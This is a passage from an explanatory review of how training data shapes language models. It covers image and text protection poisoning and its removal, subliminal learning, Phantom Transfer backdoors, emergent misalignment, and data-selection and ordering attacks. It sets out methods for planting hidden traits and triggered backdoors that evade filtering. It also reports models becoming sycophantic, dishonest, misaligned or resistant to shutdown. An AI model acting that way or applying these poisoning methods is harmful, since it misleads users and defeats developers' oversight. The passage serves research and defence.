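| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 37.7 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 41.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 72.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 39.9 |
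| RACE (reading) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 83.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |

The protection varies widely by subject. Training on the protected data made the model much worse on school science and medicine. But on competition mathematics the unauthorised trainer still got more than three quarters of the benefit of the clean data, and on reading more than half. The programming result is based on only 32 test problems.

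Zhao and colleagues also tried to undo the protection by paraphrasing the text, removing punctuation and training the model on perturbed inputs. Training on perturbed inputs worked best, but none of the three methods restored full performance. The protection was weaker when the trainer adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. On some other models, TextCloak was less effective than a crude alternative. For example, adding a few random tokens to the end of each science question hurt a Llama model's performance more.

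Clean data helped surprisingly little. When 20% of the training examples were protected and the rest came from a similar public dataset, the science score still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%. This is some evidence against the idea that clean examples counteract a change that has no trigger, although protected examples may already have had their full effect at some share below 20%.

### How well the image tools hold up

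Shan and colleagues tried several ways to catch Nightshade images, and none worked well. The caption check that found 89% of the crude poison found only 47% of the Nightshade images. Other researchers then built tools to detect them.

Anyone can download the protection programs, so Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, ran them on ordinary pictures to get as many protected examples as they needed. They then trained a model to recognise the changes and subtract them. The model identified 99.98% of Nightshade images, flagged no clean ones, and removed the protection. It also worked on Glaze, and a single model could recognise several kinds of protection.

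Removing the changes may not require a special tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes eight case studies, covering six protection methods, in which ordinary image generators removed the changes when given a simple written instruction, and did so better than existing tools built for this purpose.

According to *GLEAN* (2024), the Glaze team released version 2.1 of its protection tool after earlier removal methods appeared, and the GLEAN researchers then trained a new remover on that version, with promising results. But an artist protects a picture once, before posting it, and later versions of Glaze don't protect copies that others have already saved. Someone with a saved copy can wait years for a better remover.

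### Should owners poison their work?

Shan and colleagues argue that owners have few alternatives. A site can ask crawlers to stay away and an artist can join an opt-out list, but both depend on the trainer's cooperation, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether the trainer complied. Poisoning gives the trainer a reason to comply, and the researchers present it as a way to push companies towards paying for licences. They say Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. When LightShed appeared, the University of Cambridge put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million.

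They also argue that detection would not harm owners, since a trainer who found and dropped the poisoned pictures would be doing what the owners asked. That was a good argument before LightShed. A trainer can now clean the pictures and use them anyway, so owners again depend on the trainer's goodwill. The cost of checking billions of images may still discourage some trainers, particularly small ones.

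The LightShed researchers wrote in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that these tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Artists who rely on them may post work online that they would otherwise have kept private. The researchers say they want to help build better tools and did not mean their work as an attack on artists.

A separate objection is that poisoning causes collateral damage, which increases as the poison becomes more effective. In one of the generators, 100 poisoned images of a concept also spoiled 76% of pictures of the most closely related concepts, so an attack on "dog" also affects "puppy" and "husky". Poisoning "fantasy art" also changed the results for prompts that named a well-known fantasy artist but didn't mention fantasy art. When the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, the whole model became worse than an image generator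 from 2017. That took 25,000 poisoned images in a model usually updated with 100,000 clean ones, far more than a few artists could expect to get into a large dataset. But an attack on that scale would harm everyone who used the model, including people who had nothing to do with the scraping.

Owners can reply that the trainer caused this by taking pictures without permission. That reply is fair when the trainer ignored an opt-out, but weaker when someone has copied a protected picture to another site, where even a careful trainer would see no opt-out. Intent also matters. Poison Fountain's makers want to damage AI systems in general, whereas an illustrator who protects a portfolio wants one company to leave it out.

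Many countries forbid deliberate damage to computer systems, but it is unclear how such laws would apply to someone who alters only their own picture and leaves it for others to take. Shan and colleagues defend Nightshade as a way to protect copyright but do not discuss whether an owner could be liable for the damage. Glaze is designed to protect an artist's style, although the University of Cambridge notes that copyright covers specific works and not style.

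## Traits passed on by data that never mentions them

In what researchers call subliminal learning, a language model with some trait (the teacher) writes text about something else, and a second model (the student) picks up the trait by training on that text. Attackers who hide poison in clean-looking examples usually have to calculate those examples carefully, but subliminal learning can produce a similar effect without any calculation.

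### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nature published their study in April 2026. They used a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message) to tell a model that it loved owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and threw out every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, the copy came to prefer owls.

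Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that when the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1, students trained on its numbers named its favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the preference. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems.

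Teachers also passed on harmful tendencies in the same way. The team used misaligned teachers, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, for example by giving malicious advice. A student trained on such a teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the team had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another student became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's mathematical reasoning, even though the team had kept only harmless-looking examples with correct answers, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

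The team looked for hidden hints in the data by reading many examples and asking language models to classify them, but neither method reliably found the trait. Changing the student model gives better evidence. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but did not have this effect on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. If the numbers had contained a general reference to owls, other models should have been able to pick it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same partly trained model.

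Skills can pass on too, not just simple traits such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated questions from the Alpaca dataset. A student trained on those answers, with the same base model as the teacher (the model before this fine-tuning), improved at letter counting from about 27% to 60% in the best set-up. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

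### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer of this kind is unavoidable in a simplified case. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher has moved only slightly from those weights, one small step towards imitating the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher. This is true whatever inputs the student trains on.

The argument is short. Let θ₀ stand for the shared starting weights and Δ for the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. On the chosen inputs, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

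δ = ηJᵀJΔ

The dot product of the two changes shows whether they point in similar directions:

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves partly towards the teacher or, if JΔ is zero, doesn't move at all. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one gradient step on a loss L that rewards loving owls. Then Δ points in a direction that lowers L, so to a first approximation the student's step also lowers L or leaves it unchanged.

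A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 0. The weight *a* sets the model's preference for owls, and the numbers the model writes depend on a + b. The teacher has a = 1 and b = 0, so its number output is 1 higher than the student's. When the student is trained on the teacher's numbers, gradient descent raises both weights equally, because the output depends only on their sum, until a = b = ½. The student then writes numbers like the teacher's and has half the teacher's preference for owls.

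Real training takes thousands of steps, and the theorem covers only one. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. They used small networks with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights then learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student read real digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on one.

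The push towards the teacher's skill was very weak. The two gradients pointed in similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the extra outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that many tiny pushes in the same direction caused the transfer.

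The case where JΔ is zero also matters, because the output the student copies may reveal nothing about the trait. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained ordinary and quantum networks to recognise digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. Students copied only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student confused trousers with sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did. In convolutional networks, which process images through small sliding filters, students picked up almost none of the error. Sharing a starting point therefore does not guarantee that a student will acquire a noticeable amount of a trait.

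### Why a different model mostly doesn't learn the trait

The two-weight model also shows why a trait may not transfer when the teacher and student have different starting points. Suppose the student's numbers depend on b − a, while *a* is still its fondness for owls. To match a teacher whose number output is 1 higher, the student moves to a = −½ and b = ½, which lowers its fondness for owls. With billions of weights, pushes towards and away from the trait would largely cancel.

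*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with matrices. When the student and teacher share a starting point, the student's update is found by taking the direction that improves the teacher's task and applying a matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Such a product can shrink a direction but can't reverse it. When the starting points differ, the two matrices come from different networks, so this is no longer guaranteed.

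Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain this in more detail for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. The vector makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which digits it writes. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes to the digits. A student with the same internal structure can reproduce those changes by learning a similar vector, which also gives it a fondness for cats. In another model, the same digits don't correspond to the vector for cats.

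Two further results support this account. Nearly all of the transfer disappeared when the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly didn't change the model's favourite animal, and subliminal learning failed too. The account is incomplete, though, because removing the learned vector from a student didn't fully remove its preference.

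The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In their experiments the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues couldn't produce it that way either. The strongest original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods aren't public. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. One student, taught to like wolves under Qwen's usual prompt, named them in 50% of answers when tested with that prompt but in only 13% with none.

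However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that LoRA isn't necessary for transfer. The experiments used pretrained models that had not yet had chat training, and the teacher and student didn't need to share starting weights, pretraining data, size or design. Transfer between two models sometimes worked in only one direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a possible explanation, arguing that the two models must share certain internal structures. Starting from the same weights is the easiest way to get these structures, but similar training data might sometimes produce them too.

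*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the best comparison of effect sizes. A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Traits can therefore pass between different models, but with number sequences the effect is much weaker.

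### Phantom Transfer

An attacker who has to guess the victim's base model is at a serious disadvantage. Phantom Transfer, which Draganov and colleagues first presented in February 2026 and revised that October, mostly avoids this problem by using ordinary language. The teacher model was instructed to answer Alpaca's questions and requests briefly and with a positive view of a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team discarded every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for that target. A language model that knew how the attack worked then rated each remaining answer three times, and the team kept only those in which it found no favourable sentiment. The surviving answers look very dull, such as one from the pro-British set explaining that an API is "a software intermediary".

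The table shows how well the attack worked on student models from several families when Google's Gemma-3 was the teacher. In the tests, each student had to name its favourite person, religion and so on.

| Student | Success, Reagan | Success, Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |

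Students trained on answers from a teacher without the positive instruction scored at or near zero. The GPT students trained on a larger dataset than the other three, after the team had randomly removed a tenth of it, so comparisons between the two groups are rough. Even so, the rates vary so much that an attacker would have trouble predicting them. The choice of teacher also mattered, since GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, perhaps because it wouldn't take on the role.

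Answers to more open-ended requests were much better at passing on the trait. A student trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for one trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests. The teacher can vary the setting, mood and vocabulary of a story, while a temperature conversion has one right answer. In further tests with 30 public figures, the attack raised the scores of more figures when the student was larger.

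Draganov and colleagues also made the preference conditional. They had one model reword the requests with a favourable view of Reagan and answer them with a favourable view of Catholicism, then filtered out references to both. Students trained on an equal mix of these examples and clean ones favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan. This is a backdoor whose trigger the team had filtered out of the training data. Using Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite worked much less well.

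### Hidden signal or faint meaning?

Phantom Transfer grew out of subliminal learning, but it may be a different effect. The lists of digits used in subliminal learning have no obvious connection to owls, whereas a short answer in English can favour Britain through its choice of words. One pro-British answer that got past the first filters included "bin liners" in a list of things people forget for a party, and another, a message of sympathy, began "Oh, love".

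Several results suggest that the students learned from faint meaning of this kind. The preference passed easily between model families, and Gemma-4, made by the same company as the teacher, was the least affected by the Reagan data. The effect survived when another model paraphrased every answer, which should remove most patterns in the exact choice of tokens but keep the meaning. Students also sometimes gave answers close to the target, so scores for Catholicism were higher when the team also accepted Christianity and Eastern Orthodoxy. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many of the same associations in pretraining, so a writing style that one model associates with Britain may also suggest Britain to others.

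Near misses are weak evidence on their own, though, because they also happen with numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. Another result is hard to explain on either view. Draganov and colleagues replaced the instruction with a steering vector and didn't filter the answers. These answers openly praised the target, yet in most settings the students named it or something similar less than 20% of the time.

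In Phantom Transfer, the student models probably pick up the trait mainly from faint traces of meaning in the text, but nobody has identified which features they learn from. If the signal is meaning, a sufficiently capable model from any family could in principle detect it when checking a dataset, but if it exists only in relation to one model's internal structure, a checker built on a different model may be unable to detect it.

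### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects its training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the requests hadn't asked for. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the rates as 20% of answers to eight questions chosen by the researchers and 6% of answers to a separate set of 48. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had fixed those questions in advance.

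In the controls, the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone wasn't responsible. Models trained on secure code didn't show the misalignment either, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026). The model seems to learn something about the kind of assistant that would give a user dangerous code without warning.

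There is good evidence that the model already represents such a character. The study of persona subspaces identified a set of internal directions in a Qwen model before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout the fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never had the harmful training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

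A security tool could flag much of the faulty code, so it is easier to find than a preference hidden in numbers. But a curator who searched the data for violence or extremism would find nothing. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) recounts that bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks have had the same broad effect. The study also found that a deliberately chosen narrow stance can spread into a broad ideology, so a developer could cause such a shift without using any harmful data.

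Later training on good examples can hide misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its misaligned answers fell almost to zero in the standard test, but returned on two of the eight questions when the system prompt made the conversation look like a coding task. After the clean training, the model behaved much like one with a backdoor, although nobody had planted a trigger.

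### Signals in preference labels

A trait can get through even when the biased model writes none of the text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of the same Qwen model. The student had no special instructions and wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The other copy, the judge, scored each sequence *c* by how much more likely it would be to write it when told to love cats:

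score = log p(c, told to love cats) − log p(c, neutral)

The researchers marked the highest-scoring sequence as better and the lowest-scoring one as worse, then used these pairs for preference training. They repeated this with lions and pandas. As a check, they trained students on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The table shows how often each student gave the animal a higher probability than a control student did.

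| Animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% |

The results for cats and lions are notable because both sets of students saw the same text and differed only in which sequence was marked as better. There was no clear effect for pandas. A second round, in which the trained student wrote new sequences for the judge, gave a weaker signal.

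But this judge measured exact probabilities, whereas models that label preference data normally read two answers and state which is better. When the researchers had the judge choose that way, the students didn't learn the intended preference, and for cats they moved in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning the judge to favor the animal helped with lions but still failed with cats. An ordinary AI judge that favors an animal would therefore probably not pass on that preference this way, but someone deliberately building a biased preference dataset could use the probabilities.

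### Public datasets written by models

In many public instruction datasets, including Alpaca, one model wrote all the answers. If that teacher model is biased, its answers make up the whole dataset, whereas an outsider who poisons web data by posting comments struggles to reach a poison rate of 0.1%. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples, which a dataset the size of Alpaca provides. Mixing in answers from other sources should help, at least against Phantom Transfer, whose effect depends on the share of the data that is poisoned.

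Removing offensive or off-topic answers does little to prevent this, so users of a dataset also need to know its origin, especially which model wrote the answers, what instructions it had and whether anyone had fine-tuned it first. The risk is highest when the student and teacher share a base model, which is common because companies use their own models to write training data for later versions. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to cheat on its tasks. Its written reasoning might look harmless and still pass on the tendency to cheat. Choosing a teacher from another model family makes that kind of transfer much less likely, but Phantom Transfer shows that opinions can still pass to the student through the wording of the answers.

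A published record of the teacher model would help honest curators more than it would stop an attacker, who could leave the instruction to love Catholicism out of it. Honest curators also have reason to care, since every teacher has some leanings that nobody asked for. The experiments used teachers with strong, planted preferences, so they don't show how much of an ordinary model's milder preferences would pass to its students.

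## Steering a model by choosing which clean examples to keep

A curator can give a model a new trait by keeping some examples from an ordinary dataset and dropping the rest, without writing or altering any. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) used a method they call logit-linear selection to pick English answers that taught a model to reply in Spanish. Every example they kept was genuine, so someone who checked the selection against the original dataset would find no alterations.

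### Scoring a preference pair

The method works best on preference data, where each example has a prompt *p*, a chosen answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The curator describes the desired behaviour in a system prompt *s*, such as an instruction to answer everything in Spanish. A language model then scores every pair:

score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

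The first bracket measures how strongly the model favours the chosen answer when it has the system prompt, and the second measures the same thing without it. A positive score means the system prompt makes the model favour the chosen answer more.

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are both in English, with log-probabilities of −40 and −42. Telling the model to answer in Spanish lowers these to, say, −60 and −62.3. The difference between them rises from 2 to 2.3, so the pair scores 0.3. The score is positive, even though neither answer contains Spanish, because the instruction lowers the chosen answer's log-probability slightly less than the rejected one's.

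The curator divides each score by the length of the answers, discards pairs with negative scores, keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the rest, and trains a student model on those pairs without the system prompt. Magistrali and colleagues used a similar score to decide which number sequence to mark as better, whereas in logit-linear selection the labels already exist and the curator does not change them.

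### Why weak correlations add up

Most of the selected pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, and any one of them barely moves the model. The explanation for their combined effect starts from an assumption about log-probabilities. It says that a list of numbers φ(s) can stand for each system prompt, and another list ψ(p, r) for each prompt and answer, so that

log P(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

A model's log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every pair of prompt and answer. If the assumption holds, the table is approximately low rank, which means that a list of about 10,000 numbers for each row and each column is enough to approximately reconstruct it. Each list is tiny compared with the table.

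The full table is far too big to compute, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty computed parts of similar tables in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), with up to 10,000 text openings and 10,000 continuations. The error of a low-rank approximation fell as a power law as the lists got longer, and the pattern looked much the same in smaller parts of a table. The pattern was absent in untrained models and appeared early in pretraining.

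Let v = φ(s) − φ(no prompt) stand for the change that the system prompt makes, and d = ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻) for the difference between the two answers in a pair. Substituting these into the score gives

score ≈ v · d

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on the same work, Syla and Li (2026) also assume that fine-tuning mainly moves the model's default list, φ(no prompt), and leaves ψ almost unchanged. Preference training makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, so it pushes the default list roughly in the direction D, the sum of all the *d*s. Because v · D is the sum of the scores, a subset with a high total score pushes the model towards behaving as if it had the system prompt.

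Suppose the scores of 740,000 pairs follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth average about 1.75, so these 74,000 pairs have a total score of about 130,000. The total for a random tenth would typically be within a few hundred of zero.

With enough selected pairs, the combined push can point almost exactly along *v*, even though each pair contributes little in that direction. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the *d*s vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, in each of 10,000 directions. A typical selected *d* then has a length of about 100, of which only 1.75 lies along *v*, a cosine similarity of less than 0.02. Anyone reading such a pair would see no connection with the behaviour. When the curator adds up 74,000 of them, the parts along *v* total 130,000, while the parts in the other directions mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 27,000.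 The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with *v*. With only 1,000 selected pairs, it would be just under 0.5.

Real pairs also have other differences in common. For example, the chosen answer is usually better than the rejected one, so a direction towards better answers also adds up across the pairs.

In the talk *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, Shetty (2026), one of the method's inventors, presents a theorem for the case where the scoring model is close to the student. Under the theorem, training on the selected pairs shifts the student's preferences across the dataset in a way that correlates with the shifts the system prompt would cause. The theorem doesn't cover how often the student will answer in Spanish. Stanford's reading-group slides, *Subliminal Effects* (2026), list as an open question whether low rank explains these effects.

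### What the selected pairs did

The main experiments used Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference pairs for training helpful assistants. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model scored the pairs, and the team kept the top tenth after removing examples directly related to the target behaviour.

In the first set of tests, the system prompt told the scoring model to love a certain animal and mention it in everything it wrote. The team removed every pair that mentioned the animal, trained a student on the selected pairs, and sampled 100 answers to each of ten general questions. The students mentioned the animal in answers on unrelated subjects. One answer about household budgeting warned of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill.

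In the language tests, students began answering in the target language even though the team used only English pairs. They must have learned the language in pretraining, and the selected pairs brought out that ability.

The third system prompt described an evil ruler who wanted to subordinate humanity. Students trained on pairs selected using this prompt gave more harmful answers, as judged by another model. When asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, one student recommended punishing dissent and suppressing rivals. This is a fairly easy test of the persona because the question already casts the student as a ruler.

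The selected pairs also worked on students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an independent test with two behaviours, malice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An Olmo 2 model with 1 billion parameters picked 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for each behaviour. The researchers trained five students on them, including Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These students showed more of the intended trait than both the original models and students trained on random pairs, so preference training in general wasn't responsible. The researchers could also often recover a description of the trait from the selected pairs. An attacker could therefore use a small model to choose data that affects much larger ones.

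The theory explains this transfer if different models have similar lists ψ for the same prompts and answers. Taken literally, it also predicts that number sequences should pass a preference for owls between unrelated models, but they mostly don't in experiments on subliminal learning. Perhaps models represent ordinary answers more similarly than they represent lists of digits, which would fit Phantom Transfer, where opinions passed between model families through ordinary English.

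### Where selection works badly

Ordinary fine-tuning data has only one answer per prompt, so the score becomes log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p). Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tried this version with eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the nineteenth century. For each behaviour, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 150 selected examples. Only four of the eight datasets measurably increased the intended behaviour. The small size of the datasets may partly explain this, because weak correlations have few examples over which to add up.

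Aden-Ali and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning datasets would work less well, because their examples are less varied and tend to push the model in a shared direction of their own. The Spanish case is also difficult because an instruction to write Spanish makes almost any English answer less likely, so nearly every example would have a negative score. In a pair of answers, this penalty applies to both and largely cancels out.

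Selection also needs pairs whose scores differ enough. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, applied it to a dataset in which one large model had written all the chosen answers and one small model all the rejected ones. Although the method worked on Tulu 2.5, here the pairs selected for sycophancy made students hardly more sycophantic than random pairs did, probably because almost every pair already carried a little of the trait. If scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top tenth average 1.18, only slightly more than a random tenth.

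The effect also depends on the training method, including the rank used in LoRA fine-tuning, which determines the number of added weights. In follow-up experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model trained on the top 5% of pairs for an owl prompt mentioned owls in its stories more often at higher ranks. With number sequences, however, models with higher ranks needed much more data to pick up a trait.

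The same experiments qualify the claim by Nief, Fu and colleagues that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. With a well-chosen learning rate and up to a million number sequences, students acquired the trait even when training changed all their weights. Nobody has a good explanation for the opposite trends. The comparison used different animals and student models, and the increase with rank didn't appear when the researchers asked the preference-trained students to name a favourite animal in one word.

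### Changing only the order

Someone who controls how a training program reads its data can do damage without even dropping examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, considered an attacker who has got into the storage system or the software that feeds data to the model. After one pass through *N* batches with learning rate η, the weights are approximately

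θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ g_j + η² Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k

where g_j is the gradient of batch *j* at the starting weights and H_j describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order. The second contains only pairs in which batch *k* came before batch *j*, so changing the order changes the result.

A model with one weight, *w*, starts at *w* = 0 and trains on two examples with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². With a learning rate of 0.5, one step on the first example and then one on the second leaves *w* at −0.25, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.05, the results are −0.0025 and 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, because the effect of order is proportional to the square of the learning rate.

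The attacker in the experiments trained a smaller model alongside the victim's and used the smaller model's errors to sort the data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, changing only the order of whole batches cut accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting individual pictures by difficulty, so that some batches contained mostly easy ones and others mostly hard ones, left the model guessing almost at random. The attack was less effective on text. In a news classification task, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, while sorting individual articles cut accuracy from 91% to between 57% and 89%, depending on the order.

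Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only unaltered pictures with correct labels. They looked for real pictures whose combined gradient approximated that of a poisoned batch, much as Geiping and colleagues did with slightly altered pictures. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned pictures. The attack chooses which pictures go into a batch, so it relies on selection as well as order.

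Souly and colleagues later found that a backdoor's strength depended on where the poisoned examples appeared in the fine-tuning data, which supports the general point that order matters. But their data contained poison, so the result doesn't confirm that order alone can plant a backdoor, least of all in a large language model.

### Accidental effects of ordinary curation

Deliberately choosing which preference data to keep clearly works as a way to steer a model. Ordinary curators also select examples, usually for quality, and the scores they use could happen to correlate with some unwanted behaviour.

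The earlier example gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a quality score and the behaviour score are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. The top tenth by quality then have an average behaviour score of 1.75ρ. If ρ is 0.05, that average is about 0.09, one twentieth of what deliberate selection achieves. Over 74,000 pairs it still adds up to about 6,500, 24 times the typical total for a random tenth. So a weak correlation could have some effect in a large dataset, though the push towards quality would be 20 times stronger. None of these studies measured ρ for a real quality filter, so the actual size of the effect is unknown.

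Olmo 3 provides the best evidence that neutral-looking data can have such effects by accident. Blank and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected with one of 11 messages. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

The preference data contained no examples of a model giving in to users. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of those, usually to point out something the model had missed. But in nearly half the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time,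 and swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced this to 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Six other preference-training methods had at least as strong an effect as the one used for Olmo 3. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone had less than half the effect, which suggests that students learned mostly from the contrast between the two models. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious answer pairs made little difference.

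This was an accident in a real training pipeline, but it came mainly from the choice of models that wrote the answers, rather than from which finished pairs the curators kept. In another large part of the data, which is closer to ordinary selection, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by 23 models. Training on these pairs alone also increased sycophancy, but by less than half as much as training on the full dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to be both more sycophantic and more likely to win such comparisons. If so, selecting for quality also selects slightly for sycophancy. But the preference stage of Tülu 3, an earlier model whose preference data also came from a GPT judge, slightly reduced sycophancy.

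Adding a whole dataset can also have side effects. Ye and colleagues cite a collection of business-skills examples that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model less honest. They designed only eight of a sample of 64 of their own datasets to make a model resist being shut down, but 67% of the sample had that effect. They think this was mostly because fine-tuning made the model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving stock refusals. The datasets also came from a search for surprising side effects, so the results don't show how often an ordinary curator would cause one by chance.

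## What routine filters remove, and the effect on the model

Most curators filter data to improve a model or make it cheaper to train, not to steer it. Their filters still discard nearly everything a crawler collects. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied common filters to a random sample of Common Crawl from before 2023. The first three rows of the table show single filters, and the last two show whole pipelines.

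| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (these and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, removal of copies, quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Researchers have measured many times whether routine filters remove text by or about some groups more often than other text. They have rarely tested whether a model trained on the remaining text works less well for those groups, though critics of the filters often conflate the two claims.

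### Word blocklists

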